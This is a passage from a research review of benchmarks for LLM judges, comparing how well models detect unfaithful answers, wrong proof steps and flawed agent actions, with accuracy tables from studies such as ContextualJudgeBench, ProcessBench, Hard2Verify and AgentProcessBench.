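Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of transfer in *Does Context Matter?* with ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of answers to questions about supplied documents. The judge has to apply four criteria in order. It first checks whether the document contains an answer, because if it doesn't, the correct response is to refuse. If both responses attempt an answer, the judge prefers the one that is more faithful to the document. If they are equally faithful, it prefers the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one. In one pair, the question is who has the first pick in the NBA draft. Both responses name the Minnesota Timberwolves for 2015, but one adds that the Los Angeles Lakers got the first pick in 2018, which the document doesn't support.

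The benchmark uses consistent accuracy, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the highest average, 55%, and SFRJudge-70B, the highest-scoring trained judge, averaged 51%. On faithfulness in question answering, o1 scored 84% and SFRJudge-70B 61%, but on conciseness o1 scored 15% and SFRJudge-70B 45%. Much of o1's low average therefore comes from its preference for longer answers rather than trouble checking facts.

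MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsupported claims, scored 83% on faithfulness in question answering and 70% on faithfulness in summaries, beating SFRJudge-70B on both. As in JETTS, a small specialized model beat a much larger general judge. But the comparison favors MiniCheck because it scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot change its verdict, and guessing would give it 50% instead of 25%.

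Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the explanations for correct verdicts in ContextualJudgeBench relied on the right criterion. Counting only those that did lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although most correct verdicts on refusals and faithfulness passed. Telling the judge exactly which criterion to apply helped only slightly, so the complicated instructions were not the main problem. Taking a majority vote among three judges, or among ten verdicts from one judge, didn't help much either. The team suggests that judges had been trained on so little of this work that repeated sampling couldn't produce better verdicts.

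Newer models do well on at least one test of this kind. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen LLM judges 3,000 answers from the question-answering part of HaluEval, along with the relevant evidence. All of them scored between 84% and 90%. These scores understate the accuracy of the best judges because some of the labels are wrong. In a sample of 240 answers, a human reviewer found 24 that JEV and GPT-6 had both apparently misjudged but whose labels the evidence did not support. With corrected labels, JEV scored 96% and GPT-6 scored 98%. Label errors on this scale are too rare to explain why Prometheus scored near 50% on HaluEval.

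In the same study, judges did much worse without evidence. Three judges agreed with 69–70% of the labels on summaries when they had the source document. On general responses without any reference, they agreed with only 54–56%, close to guessing, though their average reported confidence was 91–96%. The two sets of texts also differ in content, so missing evidence may not account for the whole difference.

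### Reading a verdict off the text and working it out

JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. Li and colleagues compared it with the same sixteen judges on several tasks. RewardBench contains pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning, while JudgeBench tests whether the judge can pick the objectively correct answer in each pair. In the final-answer task, the judge checks a reply against a trusted answer. The other judges included Qwen3-32B, run without its thinking mode, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preferences.

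| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 64% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 67% | 84% | 94% |
| JEV | 93% | 79% | 87% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 93% | 88% | 97% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 94% | 71% | – | – |

The LLM judges score within seven points of each other on RewardBench but are 29 points apart on JudgeBench. Both tests use pairs, so a change of format can't explain the difference. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 19 points lower on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, so the drop isn't limited to models specially trained as judges, though GPT-6's score did not drop.

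Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a judge can read the verdict directly from the text or has to work something out. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 wherever the text was enough, as with chat quality, refusals of harmful requests, and answers checked against supplied evidence. Where the judge had to work something out, JEV trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The difference is clearest in code, where both judges scored 99–100% on pairs with a bug visible in the program text, but JEV trailed by 21 points on pairs that required tracing what the program does.

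Misleading style also reduced JEV's accuracy more than GPT-6's. JEV's accuracy fell from 85% on pairs with matching styles to 77% when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, while GPT-6's fell from 92% to 90%. Sensitivity to style may plausibly result from preference training, but the study examines JEV only as a finished product, so it cannot connect JEV's errors to its training data.

If these cases are hard because the judge must work out the answer, supplying the answer should help a lot. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that it did in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. In one part of their benchmark, the judge reads model-written reasoning, about 3,000 tokens on average, and decides whether its final answer is correct. Averaged over eight model settings, accuracy was 55% without a reference answer and 82% with one, though the text was just as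 long in both cases. With a reference, the judge only had to compare final answers, so the higher score doesn't mean that it could find a faulty step.

### Longer texts and more turns

Long solutions have more steps, so a judge that struggles with length can appear to struggle with steps. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench from research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and reasoning, with an average output of about 9,250 tokens. Most earlier judge benchmarks used answers of a few hundred tokens or fewer. The best combination of model and instructions scored 67%, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56%. Ties partly explain these low scores. In several parts of the benchmark, judges score reports separately, and the team checks whether the scores rank each pair as the experts did. A judge that gives two reports the same score gets no credit if the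 experts preferred one.

To see whether length itself was the problem, the team split the outputs in each dataset into quarters by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges across them. Accuracy generally fell with length for the reasoning texts, the surveys and one of two sets of research reports. For the other set of reports, it peaked in the second-shortest quarter. It did not fall for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer texts, and it showed no clear trend for the medical reviews. Longer reasoning may also come from harder problems, so even the decline for the reasoning texts may not be due to length.

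Li and colleagues reached a similar view with shorter texts. The gap between JEV and GPT-6 hardly changed with length on RewardBench or HaluEval. On JudgeBench, it grew from 11 points on the shortest third of items to 22 on the longest third. But JEV still trailed by 19 points when the two answers in a JudgeBench pair were of similar length, so a preference for longer answers did not cause the gap. On ContextualJudgeBench, accuracy fell as responses got longer, but the longest responses came from the conciseness tests, where judges did badly anyway.

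LLM judges can still overrate long, poor answers. In LongJudgeBench, one user asked how to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A judge could make this mistake by rewarding broad coverage without checking whether the response dealt with the question.

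*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on conversations more strictly than MT-Bench does. Each item is a pair of conversations based on the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one turn. The assistant might contradict something it said earlier, forget an early instruction, or invent an answer that the document does not contain. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, names the turn with the flaw and identifies the type of flaw. Finding the flawed turn is similar to finding the first wrong step in a solution.

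The study tested 21 general-purpose models and excluded fine-tuned judges. It rated the models on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of getting any given item right. The strongest and weakest models were almost 1,200 points apart. The weakest models tended to overuse the label "evasion", which means a reply that drifts around the question. They chose it up to 42 percentage points more often than they should have. Dropping the requirement to name the type of flaw hardly changed the ranking.

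None of these models was a fine-tuned judge, so training on single-turn verdicts can't explain why the weaker ones failed. The test also doesn't show that conversations are especially hard, because it has no single-turn version of the same items. The weaker models may find subtle flaws hard to spot in single answers too.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and none of four rewritten prompts closed the gap, even when they asked for explicit comparison or step-by-step reasoning. Tang and colleagues call this a "capability ceiling", but they also note that Opus 4.7 sets its own thinking time and reached verdicts after too little deliberation. This suggests that it needed more thinking time, which the prompts had failed to supply. However, more thinking doesn't always help. In LongJudgeBench, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its average accuracy across instruction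 types from 58% to 53%, though it helped on one set of research reports and on creative writing.

### What changes along with the training

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. GPT-4 was far larger than the judges Huang and colleagues compared it with, and its base model and training were different. A weak base model could produce the same failures without narrow training. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), which compares 26 judges on coding tasks, relatively small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B could beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that lacked reasoning training.

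Prompts also differ between judges. In ContextualJudgeBench, each trained judge kept its own prompt template, with new instructions inserted. That is fair to the judges, but a difference between two judges' results may come partly from their templates.

None of these studies varies the number of turns in the training data while holding everything else fixed. To isolate that factor, someone would have to train two judges from the same base model, using the same questions and kind of labels, but with one trained on single replies and the other on whole conversations. They would then have to test both on reasoning steps and factual claims.

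A few comparisons keep the base model nearly constant. Several judges in ContextualJudgeBench were built from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Xu and colleagues also tested the ordinary Llama models. The refusal columns show how often the model preferred an answer to a refusal when the document contained the answer, and a refusal when it did not.

| Model | Average | Faithfulness, question answering | Document has the answer | Document lacks the answer |
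|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| SFRJudge-8B | 39% | 40% | 71% | 22% |
| Skywork-8B | 32% | 39% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 58% | 60% | 48% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 51% | 61% | 88% | 32% |
| Skywork-70B | 40% | 48% | 82% | 11% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 42% | 51% | 50% | 42% |

Judge training had mixed effects on faithfulness, which requires checking an answer against a document. Both small judges improved on their base models, while the large ones split, with SFRJudge slightly ahead of Llama and the other two behind. In the last column, however, every trained judge did worse than its base. The SFRJudge and Skywork models had also become much better at preferring a real answer when the document contained one. They seem to have learned to favour substantive answers whether or not the evidence supports them. They could plausibly have learned this from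 chat preferences, since users seldom like being told that a question has no answer.

JETTS includes a similar comparison for complete answers, in which Zhou and colleagues gave ordinary Llama-3.1-8B the prompt written for SFR-Judge. Trained judges of about the same size helped much more than ordinary Llama on instruction following and somewhat more on mathematics, but they did worse on code, sometimes by a wide margin. The team did not run ordinary Llama in beam search, so JETTS lacks a matching result for steps.

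The JudgeBench scores reported by Li and colleagues also suggest that preference training doesn't always harm judgments of correctness. Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference-trained model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 71%, while the ordinary Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 67% with its thinking mode off.

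## Benchmarks in which experts marked the wrong steps

Most of the transfer tests checked whether a judge picked the better of two answers. To test whether a judge can find a mistake, researchers need solutions where the mistake's location is already known. They can plant errors in correct solutions, which is cheap, or pay experts to mark solutions that models wrote unaided. Pandit and colleagues chose experts for *Hard2Verify* because planted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. But expert marking is slow, and even experts disagree about where an argument first goes wrong.

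### How experts mark a solution

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions to problems from four public sets, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. The models divided their text into paragraphs very differently, so the team used another model to redraw the breaks so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. Half of the 3,400 solutions had the right final answer.

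Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution and identified the first wrong step, or marked every step correct. They counted invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors, along with miscalculations. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. The experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions, but the LLM judges were later tested without them.

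One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model correctly subtracted 360° to get cos 208°. It then stated that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which would make the answer 28. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the correct answer is 152. The experts marked the step with the false identity. One judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, found the same step by trying the identity on 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs.

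A judge gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the same faulty step as the experts, and for a flawless solution only if it finds no errors. The final score is balanced F1, using this stricter test for catching an error.

### Early scores on *ProcessBench*

The table gives each judge's average over the four sets, then its two success rates on Omni-MATH, where most judges had their lowest or near-lowest scores. The last three rows are process reward models (PRMs).

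| Judge | Average score | First error found, Omni-MATH | Flawless solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 32.0% | 0.8% |
| PRM trained on human step labels, 7B | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 14.0% | 41.9% |
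| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |

Some judges scored low because they were too lenient, and others because they were too strict. Llama-3.3-70B passed nine in ten flawless solutions but missed most errors. Llama-3.1-8B found slightly more errors but passed only 2 of the 241 flawless solutions. Preference training doesn't set how strict a judge should be about correctness, so it would be expected to produce both problems, though weak mathematical ability could also cause them.

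Zheng, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a badly placed threshold was to blame for the Skywork PRMs' low scores. They first used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, then used the experts' labels to find the best threshold for each set separately. This raised the 7B model's score on OlympiadBench only from 22.9 to 27.1, so the threshold was not the main problem.

The December 2024 study found that general models prompted to criticize each step beat most PRMs, and that the best open model, QwQ, had caught up with GPT-4o but still trailed o1-mini. However, QwQ's score of 71.5 came from a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o had one. With a single attempt, always choosing the most probable next token, QwQ averaged about 49, well below GPT-4o. That method may suit reasoning models badly, so a fair score for comparison probably lies between 49 and 71.5.

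The first finding did not hold for later PRMs. In the comparison that Xu and colleagues published with their FARE judges in October 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 and the much smaller ActPRM-7B scored 76.0, both far above GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 84.6, and their 20-billion-parameter judge scored almost as high. By then the benchmark no longer separated good judges from excellent ones. Its problems had also been public for years, so judges may have seen some of them, with solutions, during training.

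### Olympiad proofs and stricter marking

*Hard2Verify* appeared in the same month and used newer, harder material. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten competitions, all published in 2024 or 2025, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They kept 200 solutions after discarding unusable output, such as solutions with only a few long, dense steps. Most of the material is open-ended, with no short final answer that a judge could remember or look up (78.5% by their count, compared with 10.3% of *ProcessBench*).

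The team employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators marked every step, guided by the official solution and aided by software, including language models. A first reading took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators followed the strict marking convention. If the words "follows similarly" stood in for the proof of a second case, they had to check that it did. If a proof left out a case, so that no particular step contained the mistake, they marked the concluding step as wrong.

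The two scores in the table are balanced F1 for labelling every step and for naming the first wrong one.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Step score | First-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
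| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

*ProcessBench* uses the same first-error task, so the scores can be compared. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on *ProcessBench* to 2.5 on the new proofs, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The *ProcessBench* averages include easy school arithmetic, which exaggerates the drops. But both models also did far worse on the new proofs than on the Omni-MATH problems alone, where Llama scored 43.0 and the PRM 71.1.

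Any of several differences between the two benchmarks could have caused the falls. The problems in *Hard2Verify* are harder, and its solutions were written by stronger models, are mostly proofs, and are much longer. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured an average of about 2,000 tokens per solution in *Hard2Verify* and about 760 in the olympiad-level parts of *ProcessBench*. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on this material.

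### Weak judges pass almost everything

When Pandit and colleagues ranked the LLM judges from strongest to weakest, the share of wrong steps the judges rejected fell towards zero, while the share of correct steps they accepted rose gradually towards 100%. Weak judges scored badly because they called nearly every step correct.

Judges flagged no step in most of the flawed solutions, so strict marking is not the main cause of this pattern. Strict marking could produce a similar pattern by itself if judges caught an error but accepted the later steps that relied on it. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were flawless and 158 contained an error. Llama-3.3-70B flagged no step in 132 of the 158 flawed solutions, and GPT-4.1 flagged none in 126. In the first-error task, Llama named the right step in only 2 of the 158.

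GPT-5 did much better, but it too rejected flawed solutions more often than it located the error. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions when it labelled every step, but correctly identified the first wrong step in 99 when asked to name only that step. The two tasks used different prompts, which accounts for some of the difference.

GPT-5 rejected fewer flawless solutions than its error rate on individual steps would suggest. It accepted 94.4% of correct steps, so if its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 59% of flawless nine-step solutions. It passed 36 of the 42 flawless solutions, or 86%. Its false alarms probably fell mostly on correct steps in solutions that contained an error elsewhere, although flawless solutions may also have been shorter than average.

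One of the two examples that Pandit and colleagues examined closely shows what a missed error looks like. The problem, A1 from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, is to find every real number α for which the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n. The brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers.

To see what a proof needs, write α as m + β, where m is a whole number and β is the part after the decimal point. For n = 2, the sum is 3m + ⌊2β⌋, which has to be even. For n = 3, it is 6m + ⌊2β⌋ + ⌊3β⌋, which has to be a multiple of 3. Together, these two conditions leave only the following possibilities:

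- m is even and β is at least 0 but less than 1/3
- m is odd and β is at least 2/3 but less than 1

The even integers have an even m and β = 0. A complete proof must rule out every other α on both lines. Claude Sonnet 4's proof placed every α other than an even integer on the second line and covered only that case. It omitted numbers such as 0.2, which is on the first line. For α = 0.2, the first five terms are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their sum of 1 is not a multiple of 5. So 0.2 fails the condition, as the final answer requires, but the proof doesn't show why.

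The experts marked the step wrong because of the missing case. They also objected that the proof invoked a theorem about how evenly the multiples of a number spread out without spelling out the estimate it needed. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. In the other example, it accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved at only one point.

In the first example, the final answer was right, so comparing it with the official one would not have exposed the error. To reject the step, a judge has to work out which cases are possible and notice that one is missing. A judge that rewards clear, confident mathematical prose would pass it. However, because the team chose them by hand from one judge's output, these examples can't be used to estimate how many of the missed errors are of this kind.

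None of the LLM judges here was fine-tuned on single chat answers, so such training can't explain their leniency. General training on human preferences might explain it, but *Hard2Verify* has no pairwise version of the same solutions to test that.

### What process reward models learn to predict

PRMs are built to score steps, so their poor results need a different explanation. One is that many PRMs are trained on labels that estimate whether a solution can still reach the right final answer. To label a step this way, developers have a model finish the solution several times from that point and count how often it gets the right answer.

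The bookshop solution contains the line 2 × 45 = 80. If a model continues from that line eight times, and in six of those attempts corrects the error and reaches $280, the estimated chance of success is 75%. The step is then labeled promising even though the multiplication is wrong. On a hard problem, a valid step can get a label of zero because the model is too weak to finish the argument and fails all eight times.

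Zheng, Zhang and colleagues make both objections to this method. The labels depend on which model does the finishing, so they may not carry over to solutions by other models. And a right final answer is poor evidence that the steps were right, especially on hard problems. Among *ProcessBench* solutions with the right final answer, the experts still found a wrong step in these shares:

| Problem set | Right answer, but at least one wrong step |
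|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

A PRM trained on success estimates should therefore get worse as problems get harder. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on such estimates, dropped from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH. The team's own PRM, trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, dropped from 68.2 to 44.3. Both fell by about 24 points, so human labels raised the scores without removing the effect of difficulty. Some of the gap between the two PRMs may also come from differences in their base models.

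More recent evidence also favors real step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low on *ProcessBench*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result, helped by large-scale step-level supervision.

That makes the same model family's poor result on *Hard2Verify* harder to explain by labels alone. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had good step supervision by the field's standards, yet it rejected only 22% of wrong steps. Proofs without a short final answer may be too unlike the problems it trained on. A PRM also doesn't write out its reasoning, so it can't work through a doubtful claim. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues credit the better results of prompted models partly to their ability to think before they answer.

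Some PRMs did better than some general models. In the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beat GPT-4.1 by 16 points and almost matched Claude Sonnet 4. UniversalPRM-7B, a small model, scored 60.3 on labelling steps, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and far above GPT-4.1. However, the PRMs had an advantage because Pandit and colleagues tuned their cut-offs on 100 solutions from the benchmark. The Qwen PRMs' percentages are consistent with testing on the other 100, only 18 of which were flawless, so their scores are rather uncertain.

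The team is too harsh in describing the Qwen PRMs as far below random guessing in the first-error task. It assumes that a guesser would score 50. Someone who tossed a coin to pass or reject each solution, and then blamed one of nine steps at random in those they rejected, would find the first error in about 6% of flawed solutions. Their balanced F1 would be about 10, well below the PRM's 37.3.

### Why the top score has not risen since GPT-5

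Wang, Singh and colleagues tested newer models on *Hard2Verify* in 2026. They were studying panels of judges but first measured each model alone. The table shows the step scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Step score | Wrong steps flagged | Flagged steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 ± 2.8 | 82.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 62.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 59.4% | 79.4% |
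| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 ± 3.7 | 56.5% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 ± 4.4 | 55.5% | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.4 ± 4.5 | 50.3% | 85.0% |

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, yet it scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5. The prompts differed, so the team also ran GPT-5.4 with the original *Hard2Verify* prompt. It scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error.

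The new prompt may explain why the other models scored poorly. It requires the judge to rate each objection from 1 to 5 for specificity and drop any rated below 4. A judge that detects a possible gap but can't describe it precisely will therefore not report it. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both studies, scored 74.6 with the original prompt and 65.4 with the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but I would not take that as a sign that Google's models got worse at checking proofs.

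But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 used the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why GPT-5.4 failed to beat GPT-5. Errors in the labels are a more likely reason. If the experts had mislabelled 8% of correct steps and 8% of wrong ones, a perfect judge would score 92, and at 15% it would score 85. GPT-5.4 flagged about 15% of the steps that the experts had accepted. Some of those steps may have real gaps that the experts missed, much as a human reviewer of HaluEval found labels that the evidence did not support. To find out, experts would have to reread the steps where the best judges disagree with the labels.

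Experts marking a proof must also judge how much justification is enough. Two competent mathematicians can agree on every fact in a step and still disagree about whether it needs more explanation. A model could therefore get better at mathematics without agreeing more closely with one team's marks.

Models may also have improved little at this task between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Label errors can't explain the ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the benchmark could still distinguish these judges in early 2026. The plateau covers only GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Stronger models have followed, including GPT-6, which did much better than GPT-4.1 at picking correct answers on JudgeBench. The results up to GPT-5.4 don't show how these newer models would score on this benchmark.

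### Code, science and tool-using agents

Mathematics is convenient for testing judges because experts can usually agree on whether one step follows from another. Two other benchmarks cover work where that is less clear, and judges make more varied mistakes on them.

DeltaBench contains 1,236 long chains of reasoning by models such as DeepSeek-R1, covering mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. Human annotators labelled each chain in sections, which are groups of consecutive steps on one sub-task. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran three of their judges on 1,226 of these chains, leaving out ten very long ones for which Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing. On a measure where random guessing would score 50, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8, Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, and gpt-oss-120b scored between 53 and 56 in three runs.

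GPT-5.4 flagged 62.5% of the wrong sections, but also about 39% of the good ones. Because only about one section in nine was labeled wrong, just 17% of its flags matched the labels. Opus 4.6 caught fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms, and 17% of its flags matched as well.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as an error. DeltaBench's scoring treats useless sections as errors, even if they contain no false statements, and a judge looking for false statements may not flag those. The judges also had instructions to flag every section that relied on an earlier mistake. If the annotators applied that rule less strictly, the judges would raise false alarms by following their instructions. The scores combine all subjects, including mathematics, so they can't show whether code or science is harder to check than proofs.

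In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that use tools. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, which included answering questions from Wikipedia, researching on the web, calling software functions and talking to users under a set of policies. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps. Each step is one message from the agent, so a step here is also a turn.

Each step gets one of three labels: correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). The neutral label exists because an agent often has to try things without knowing whether they will work. If it opens a sensible web address and gets an error page, it has made no progress but hasn't made a mistake. After a wrong step, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something independent. In one example, the agent accepted a user's claim without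 looking it up. Its message may read well, so a judge can see that the step is wrong only by noticing that the agent never called the tool to check the claim.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
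| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The second column also gives credit when the judge and annotators agree that a run contains no error. Neither column is balanced between correct and incorrect cases, which favors lenient judges. The published shares of correct steps imply that a judge that always answered +1 would label about 63% of steps correctly, more than Llama-3.3-70B did.

Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both gave +1 too often, Qwen more so. Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. The bias toward acceptance therefore extends beyond mathematics. Neutral steps are hard to label partly because it may become clear only later whether a search was useful, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

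Some judges were too strict instead. On the function-calling tasks, about 77% of steps were correct, but GPT-5.2 with thinking labelled only 65% of all steps correctly, so it must have marked down at least one in seven of the correct steps. Fan and colleagues list "overthinking", in which a judge invents constraints that the task never imposed, among the common mistakes. GPT-5.2 Chat did better than the thinking version on these tasks and on the conversations with users, and the team suspects that its training for dialogue helped. This is weak evidence that chat training is not always a handicap when a judge has to check steps.

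Judges did worse on longer runs, particularly at finding the first error. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, the share of steps they labelled correctly was 4 to 13 percentage points lower, and their success at locating the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. Longer runs may also come from harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Judges that labelled steps well also tended to be right about whether the whole task had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81 across the models. This suggests that the two tasks share much of the same skill, as in JETTS, where judges that helped more with complete answers also tended to help more with partial ones. But training on the annotators' labels also helped. After the team trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, rewarding it for matching the annotators, its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task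 appears in five runs, so some tasks may have been in both groups, which would overstate the improvement to expect on new tasks.

### Few problems, disputed labels and imposed step boundaries

*Hard2Verify* has 1,860 marked steps but only 80 problems, and 39 of those come from two International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. Up to three solutions address the same problem, so a judge that misinterprets one problem can be penalized several times. Wang, Singh and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling solutions as if they were independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The acceptance rate for flawless solutions is especially fragile because there are only 42 such solutions, so one changed verdict moves the rate by more than two percentage points.

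GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also graded their own solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's. Both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so a judge's score depends partly on which model wrote the solutions.

Experts often disagree about where the first error is. The first three experts all agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in *ProcessBench*, compared with 96% of the error-free GSM8K solutions. *ProcessBench* dropped cases on which too few experts agreed, which made the labels cleaner but may also have removed some of the hardest cases. A judge could therefore do well on the benchmark and still struggle with arguments that mathematicians disagree about.

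In *AgentProcessBench*, two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps after seeing labels suggested by three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 runs without those suggestions, it matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions introduced little bias. Gemini 3 Flash, at 81.6%, was already close to the rate at which people agreed with one another, so the benchmark has a limited ability to measure further improvement in judges.

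Dividing the text into steps is a further problem, because a judge in ordinary use usually receives undivided text. Wang, Singh and colleagues found no splitting method that satisfied them. Splitting at blank lines can break up a block of code or a long derivation. A language model can split the text more sensibly, but it may split it differently each time or change the wording as it copies. The boundaries also affect scores. If an error begins at the end of one step and its consequences appear in the next, a judge that names the second step gets no credit for finding the error.

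## Controlled experiments: what judges respond to in a chain of reasoning

Expert-marked benchmarks show how often judges miss errors but reveal less about why. Two solutions usually differ in difficulty, length and writing style at once, so it is hard to tell what led a judge to accept one. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and see whether the verdict changes. Most judges in these experiments are general-purpose models with no special training as judges.

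### The same answers with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed ten judges the same answers twice, once alone and once with the reasoning that produced them. Without reasoning first, the judges had to say "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, came from the small model Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of them right.

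When Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge, seeing the reasoning raised its pass rate, the share of answers it accepted, from 57.8% to 88.0%. The study reports "overconfidence", the wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers, of 38.2% without the reasoning and 65.8% with it. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, Qwen3-8B accepted 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. The table converts the figures for six judges in the same way. Each cell gives the result without the reasoning, then with it.

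| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Agreement with the truth | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 58% → 33% | 63% → 25% |
| Llama3-70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 54% → 41% | 58% → 40% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 79% → 53% | 78% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 74% → 74% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 63% → 76% | 69% → 76% |
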